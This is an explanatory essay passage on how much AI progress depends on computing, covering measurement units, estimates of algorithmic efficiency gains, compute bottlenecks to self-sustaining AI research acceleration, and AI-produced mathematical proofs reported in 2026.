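Gwern's main point about units is that small advantages can decide contests. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that cuts the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes gains a great deal if its profit margin is only a few percent. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2,882, and the best program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of 3,358. By the Elo formula, Komodo would score about 94 percent of the points against Carlsen in single games. Gwern calculated that it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, treating every game as a win or a loss.

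These replies refute the claim that complexity theory proves AI must remain weak. They are less relevant to how much knowledge computing brings, because gaining an advantage over a rival is not the same as adding to knowledge. If both players in a chess match buy computers ten times faster, the odds return to where they started, even though both now play better. A slightly better chemist may find a drug before a competitor does, but patients still get one new drug. The odds of winning are therefore a poor measure of what a whole society learns, though they suit a company or an army that has to beat a rival.

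### Choosing a unit that people care about

Those who expect diminishing returns can accept this arithmetic and still answer that relabeling the axis can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, but the new unit has to measure something people want more of. Match odds of 30,000 to 1 are worth little more to a player than odds of 560 to 1, since the player wins almost every match in either case.

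Counts of important findings are harder to convert to a different scale. Rescher's case rests on counts of first-rate discoveries, and part of Thorstad's rests on the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars. Ten drugs are twice as many as five, and there is no obvious reason to treat the number of drugs as the logarithm of something else. By contrast, adding 500 points to every chess player's rating would not change any predicted result, so a rating of 2,000 is not twice as good as one of 1,000 in any useful sense.

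A count still depends on what people include. Rescher's figures give a different curve for each grade of importance, and drugs are not all equally valuable. If each newer drug saved more lives than older ones did, returns measured in lives would diminish more slowly than returns measured in drugs. That difference would reflect a fact about medicine, which researchers could check, and not just a change of scale.

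Critics have applied the same test to the time horizon. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to measuring difficulty by human working time at all. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stressed that the tasks are unlike real work. A program scores the answers, the model does not have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. In its November update, METR included tasks that call for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

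Records from inside AI companies give a more realistic test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks at the company on their own:

| Human time needed | March | October | Gain in points | Successes multiplied by | Failures reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 25% |

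The longer tasks improved more when measured by the number of successes, but the shorter ones improved more when measured by the number of failures. A manager who wants finished work might count successes, while an engineer who has to repair every failed attempt might count failures.

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a time horizon of slightly less than one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are very rough because there are only two data points for each month, but they are far below 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

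Part of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, and warns that they probably take longer than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. A task that METR counts as eight hours might take an OpenAI researcher much less time. But familiarity alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than tenfold, so Naam's objection to the forecasts is serious.

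### Whether any unit is neutral

Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that without an interval scale, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off. On an interval scale, each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius stands for the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

Any measure that rises with compute can be rescaled to rise in proportion to compute, to the square root of compute or to its logarithm, without changing how the systems rank. Data that only rank systems therefore can't show that returns diminish. To show that, researchers must first choose a unit for reasons unrelated to the shape of the curve.

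In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which is essentially the prediction error in scaling laws. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, although nearly three years separate them. Time horizons doubled at least four times over such a period, even at METR's older, slower pace. Log-perplexity covers only a model's initial training, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Ord, who wrote about the limits on intelligence explosions, is concerned that the graph's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI made the measurements.

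Some comparisons do not need a unit for the result. If a chess program needs 1,000 times as much computing to reach a certain standard, that figure is the same whether the standard is expressed as a rating, a score or odds. Measures of algorithmic efficiency also avoid the problem when they compare the computing needed to reach the same result. Such figures show how much computing a result requires, but not how valuable the result is.

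The growth models offer another way around the problem, because computing speed has a unit that everyone accepts. Take the equations V = Wᵃ and dW/dt = Vᵇ, where W is knowledge and V is speed. Substituting one into the other removes W:

dV/dt = aV^(1 + b − 1/a)

As before, growth is explosive if a × b is above 1. This equation for speed stays the same if knowledge is rescaled and both original equations are rewritten to match, so the choice of unit for knowledge cannot create or prevent an explosion in computing speed. How much people would learn during the explosion does depend on the unit.

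For many practical questions, the right unit depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to win a tournament needs to know the odds of winning. An employer needs to know how long a task a model can finish at the reliability the job requires. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about 9 hours at 80 percent and only 23 minutes at 99 percent. These horizons would all double at the same pace, so an employer who needs higher reliability would see the same trend but might have to wait years longer before using the model.

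There is no comparable way to choose a unit for knowledge as a whole. Counts of first-rate findings come closest to what people usually mean by scientific progress, but they depend on who judges the findings. They would be better evidence about the returns to computing if the judges set their standards in advance and did not know how much computing each finding had used.

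## Whether better AI methods can be found without more computing

AI methods need far less training compute to reach a given result than they did a few years ago, and AI models now do part of the work of improving those methods.

Suppose an AI company can't buy any more chips. If its models can find better methods by reasoning alone, each improvement makes them better at research, and progress can keep accelerating much as it does in Moravec's equations. But if finding a better method takes large experiments, or if the method saves compute only in very large training runs, the company's methods will stop improving soon after its hardware does. Better methods would then depend on faster machines, and it would make little sense to ask which matters more.

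An AI model's thinking also uses chips. But a method that halves the computing needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so the amount of thinking can grow without more hardware.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, which was for some time the standard figure. Their study covers only initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for a later period. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

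Since 2023, developers have made large gains by training models further after their initial training, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead of prediction errors to include these gains. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability.

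They then had to separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. On average, a tenfold rise in training compute added about 0.39 points. The best models gained about 0.30 points a year more than their compute could explain. The estimate is therefore that better methods add as much each year as a sixfold rise in compute would.

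The estimated gain is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. It is fourfold using the Llama 2 models alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods must account for more of the progress elsewhere.

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, Scher tracked the least training compute a model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025. Across levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2- and 200-fold.

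| Yearly gain | Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1/9 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1/36 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 1/256 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1/3,600 |

One critic objected that Scher's result depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, which would make the models easy to match with much less. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable, because it gave a yearly gain of about twofold at one level of capability and about 30,000-fold at another.

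Scher also measured how quickly developers catch up with a result, which is often easier than reaching it first. For example, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model looks very efficient because its training compute doesn't include the compute used to develop the large model. Catching up quickly is therefore weak evidence that a company could find new methods on fixed hardware.

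All these figures include the effect of better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

### Progress without larger training runs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

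Kaplan compared the loss after initial training with a broad index of capability that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures for several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

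GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text best and still scored lower than o1 and o3. Kaplan attributed such differences to reinforcement learning, which can greatly raise capability without changing the loss from initial training.

These gains still took compute. Reinforcement learning uses it, and models such as o1 and o3 use more of it per question because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Companies also use far more compute to find a method than to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest.

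Kaplan's statement is good evidence that a company can make much better models without making its final training runs much larger. It doesn't show that the company could have found the methods behind those models without more computing. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

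### Gains that appear only at scale

Most estimates of yearly gains assume that a better method reduces compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

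Most components made little difference. A newer way of marking word order reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.44, a change in where the network rescales its internal numbers reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and a modern rule for adjusting the parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for slowing the adjustments toward the end of training changed the result by less than 5 percent.

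The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four components gives a factor of 3.55, but a model with older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

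Small improvements of this kind can't explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study implies. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at the largest change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, can use all the earlier tokens directly. The team trained both at many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers.

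At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. The reducible error fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. To match an LSTM that uses C operations, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, almost doubling with each tenfold rise in compute.

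Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. Kaplan's 2020 law implied that a company with 100 times as much compute should make its model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 DeepMind law implied that both should grow roughly tenfold. Following Kaplan's law wastes little compute in small training runs, but the waste grows as the runs get larger.

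For a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains over a 2012 LSTM:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

In a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better methods was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A university laboratory with a small budget may therefore have gained less from a decade of better methods than from better chips, while the largest companies gained more than 3,000-fold from better methods.

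Efficiency can therefore appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year with four times as much compute. Its efficiency would rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, but would not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that the gap widens. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to training runs more than 10,000 times larger than those in their experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better training settings might narrow the gap.

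Cunningham and colleagues show how scale-dependent gains could limit a company with fixed hardware. In the extreme case, the capability of its models is training compute, T, multiplied by the quality of its methods, A, until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², and better methods don't help until the company gets more compute.

But they also offer the more hopeful explanation that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. A company with a fixed budget would have reason to look for methods that work well at its own scale, as university laboratories already do. Gundlach's results cover the methods people found while compute was growing about fourfold a year, so they can't rule this out.

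The Chinese company DeepSeek is close to a real test case, because US export controls limited its access to the best chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek found better methods despite this limit. But Epoch AI notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale, so the company still needed a large training run to benefit from them.

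Some methods can also be hard to discover without large trials. If a new design is worse than the old one in small trials but better in large ones, researchers who can run only small trials will reject it. This extends Sutton's bitter lesson, since computing would then affect which methods researchers find as well as how well the methods work.

### If the growth of computing slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, examines how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. In their model, a company's spending on compute pays for both larger training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the model, this implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that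 had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years. AI models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability about seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

The model can't be used to test whether methods could keep improving without more compute, because it assumes that they can't for long. More recent evidence also fits it poorly. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about 3.6, so under the model the exponential growth rate of compute should have almost doubled. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year and would now have to grow 15- to 23-fold. Anthropic's figures make such growth in training runs very unlikely. The model might still hold for other uses of compute, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute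 devoted to running coding models rose 100-fold in six months.

### Whether research skill can replace experiments

If AI adds a great deal of research labor, the effect on progress depends on whether that labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes, but if companies barely change the mix, they probably need both.

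When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that researchers can replace compute fairly easily. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models, the estimate was close to zero, so researchers could hardly replace compute at all.

The difference comes from the growing size of the best models. If a company has 100 times as much compute as before, but a leading model also takes 100 times as much to train, the company can run only as many full-scale experiments as before.

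The two elasticity estimates lead to very different forecasts. If a company that spends equally on researchers and experimental compute got 100 times as much research labor from AI, its research output would rise about 36-fold with an elasticity of 2.6. With an elasticity of zero, output would not rise at all, because the amount of experimental compute would limit it. Which forecast is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach's comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that they can't for some of the most important methods.

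Better judgment can at least reduce the number of experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. The efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

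This is direct evidence that research skill can replace some computing. For problems like these, a company that used Claude to choose experiments could learn as much as if it had given its best experts 2.3 times the compute. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, far faster than any company's stock of chips grows.

The test doesn't show that AI can do without experiments, or that the advantage would be as large in experiments on full-sized models. Good judgment might reduce ten large trials to about four, but each would still be as large as before. As models grow, the computing needed for each trial could rise faster than the number of trials falls.

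AI models may also run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, seemingly because they had already found the easy improvements. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

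### When improvement would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in computing or in the number of human researchers. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort leads to better methods. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of methods on capability > 1

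Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The condition has the same form as a × b > 1 in the models based on Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations, but AI companies could measure every part of it.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of methods and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI, which rises about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 percent. Doubling the efficiency of methods would add about 4.5 points and so roughly double research effort, which would be just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

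The actual effect seems to be smaller. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, after Claude models had gained about 16 points. That is an increase of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But they also think the effect per point is growing, so acceleration could soon become self-sustaining.

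Disagreement about the yearly gain from better methods has only a limited effect on the condition. Researchers who estimate a smaller benefit from extra compute have to attribute a larger yearly gain to methods, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. The condition multiplies the benefit of effective compute by the yearly gain, so the differences between estimates largely cancel.

The condition can also stop holding after a while. Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks: human labor for tasks that AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data. Progress might come in spurts if AI can improve only some parts of the training process, because by Amdahl's law the other parts would limit the total gain. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

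Companies can expand their hardware, since better models bring in money for more chips. This makes acceleration easier to sustain, but it also ties progress to how fast manufacturers can supply chips and power stations can supply electricity.

*My picture of the present in AI*, from early 2026, estimates that AI makes engineers at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, methods also depend on compute for experiments, and models improve partly through larger training runs and more data.

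By November the effect appeared to be much larger. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on research and development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed that analysis from the published report.

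METR's findings make a severe shortage of experimental compute less likely for now, but they don't show that Anthropic could have accelerated on fixed hardware. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some research teams more labor and others more compute, using AI models as the extra labor to keep the cost down. If teams with more labor but no more compute made much faster progress, methods could probably improve faster than hardware for some time. If those teams were soon waiting for experiments, Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate would be the better guide.

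## Where computing has produced knowledge and where it has waited on other things

When a computer finishes a calculation, someone still has to check the answer and put it to use. In mathematics, another program can check a proof, sometimes within a day. A biologist has to make and test a newly designed protein, which can take weeks, and a company may need years to reorganize its work around a new AI model. By Amdahl's law, this remaining work limits how much a field gains from faster computing.

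### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI in mathematics, gives the example that Lean users could assume the Riemann hypothesis this way and rigorously check other results that depend on it.

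Putting a long proof into Lean used to take people years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started such a project in 2024 for Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. In the autumn of 2026 Claude completed the project in 11 days, writing about 14 million lines of code. This showed that a very long proof can now be checked without waiting for people to put it into Lean, though it added little to what mathematicians know about numbers, because nobody had doubted the theorem.

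AI models have also become much better at solving hard problems. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the score measures skill rather than new knowledge. Open problems are a better test of discovery.

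### What the proofs cost

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize each.

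The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having produced about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, each wrote about 40 tokens per second. At that rate, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to write as much. OpenAI got its answer in days because it could run the agents in parallel.

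People still made important choices. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the researchers gave that solution to the other agents and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. They also used an AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

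The agents also had a lot of earlier work to build on. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone had agreed that this would be the next prize problem to be solved, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI began its attempt only after hearing a rumor that somebody else had solved two of the prize problems.

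Most AI proofs have been far cheaper. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports the cost of solving questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a price for a small group of long-open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes a much larger collection that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026.

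| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős questions, AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| Ten long-open problems, OpenAI | unknown | 10 | about $2,000 in total |
| October collection, OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 | about 3 hours of reasoning per solution |

These prices can leave out the cost of failed attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems besides the ten it had paid to attempt without success. In the October collection, about one attempt in eleven succeeded. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, each solution took about 32 hours of reasoning in total, which is still very little for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

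The AlphaProof Nexus results also show that method and computing can replace each other. The full system combined several techniques, including a program trained on olympiad problems. A much simpler version, in which a language model wrote proofs and Lean reported errors in them, also solved all nine questions but cost more on the hardest ones.

Without machine checking, answers that are easy to generate can create a lot of work for people. In December 2025 Google DeepMind tried an earlier system, Aletheia, on 700 open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, only 6.5 percent of the answers that experts could clearly evaluate were useful. A mathematician would have had to read about 15 answers to find a useful one. Only 127 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October collection came with Lean proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted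 in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts from a group without Lean proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out, so hundreds of papers explore what would follow if he was right.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2 percent. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis and then mostly sent encouragement. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. The work took 31 million tokens in total, about 1/4,000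 of the number used for the Navier–Stokes proof.

Claude made this advance by combining recent papers on the zeros with one Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Anyone who read these papers together would have had all the ideas needed. Progress had been limited by how much skilled attention people had given the problem, and computing could supply more of it. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

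The full proof came three months later by a different route. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The work took about six weeks and started from ideas OpenAI had announced on October 6. In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied steps that went beyond what he knew. The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used decades earlier on a related problem.

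Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Specialists certified it in a day. They confirmed that the statement in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and ran several independent checking programs on the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

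Alpöge has not said how much computing he used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that he must have used far more than an individual could buy. That is likely, but the partial result in August shows that token counts can differ enormously even for related problems. Alpöge also had unusual expertise, having trained with two winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. When he left university, he had named the Riemann hypothesis as his dream.

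A human mathematician may have been close to a proof too. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but it is unfinished and Masullo says it has problems. The computing behind Alpöge's proof brought the answer forward by perhaps only a year or two if Masullo's draft turns out to work, and possibly by decades if it does not. In October Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, had suggested 2050 as a possible date.

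### Yang–Mills theory and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians have never shown that the equations make sense in four dimensions without approximations. Showing this is the first half of another Clay prize problem. The second half, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

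One of OpenAI's models proved existence in September 2026. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on the blog of Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes the company's timetable. The model wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language by September 9, the Lean version followed on October 16, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on November 10. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open prize problems on September 1. If this proof came out of that effort, finding it took about a week and checking it took two months, so even an instant search would have brought acceptance forward by only about a week.

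The proof depends heavily on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a very important milestone but did not expect it to change how physicists work. He told The Economist, in an article Mint carried as *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the main obstacle was that too few people were willing and able to carry out an extremely complicated plan.

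Witten thinks the mass gap problem is much further from being solved because nobody has left a similar plan for it. If AI solves it soon anyway, that would be good evidence that computing can supply new ideas as well as labor.

Woit disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem statement doesn't accept a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. OpenAI's proof shows that a limiting theory exists in infinite space, but not that there is only one. His objection is about how much the theorem establishes, not whether the Lean proof is correct, so a computer can't settle it by checking each step.

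On December 2 Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. Mathematicians have had only a few days to judge the proof's importance.

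### Proofs that people don't yet understand

In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a "very big leap forward". Alpöge and Claude also proved the hypothesis for a much wider family of functions, which Keating considers vastly more important than Riemann's original question. Mathematicians can now use the many theorems that depended on the hypothesis without listing it as an assumption. All this would add only one or two results to a count of solved problems.

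But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had hoped a proof would explain why it was true. Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code but no full explanation in ordinary mathematical language. Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians now know it is correct without knowing what it is. Tao said they had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

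The Navier–Stokes proof had a similar reception. It came with a 166-page paper, but James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thinks a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence. Engineers need usable methods for such models, and learning only that the equations can break down won't give them any.

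Finding a proof used to be the slow part of mathematics, but in 2026 an AI company can often find one faster than mathematicians can learn from it. Twenty-eight Fields medalists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians signed an open letter warning that companies were closing off lines of research by using open problems to test their models. But some of the AI proofs are only weeks old, and mathematicians often need years to absorb an important proof by a human author.

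AI may also speed up explanation. Woit reported that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. Keating said that mathematicians studying OpenAI's October result on the zeta function had found many familiar ideas in an unfamiliar combination. The November proof initially seemed to use completely different ingredients. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maynard thinks the proof could become one of the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

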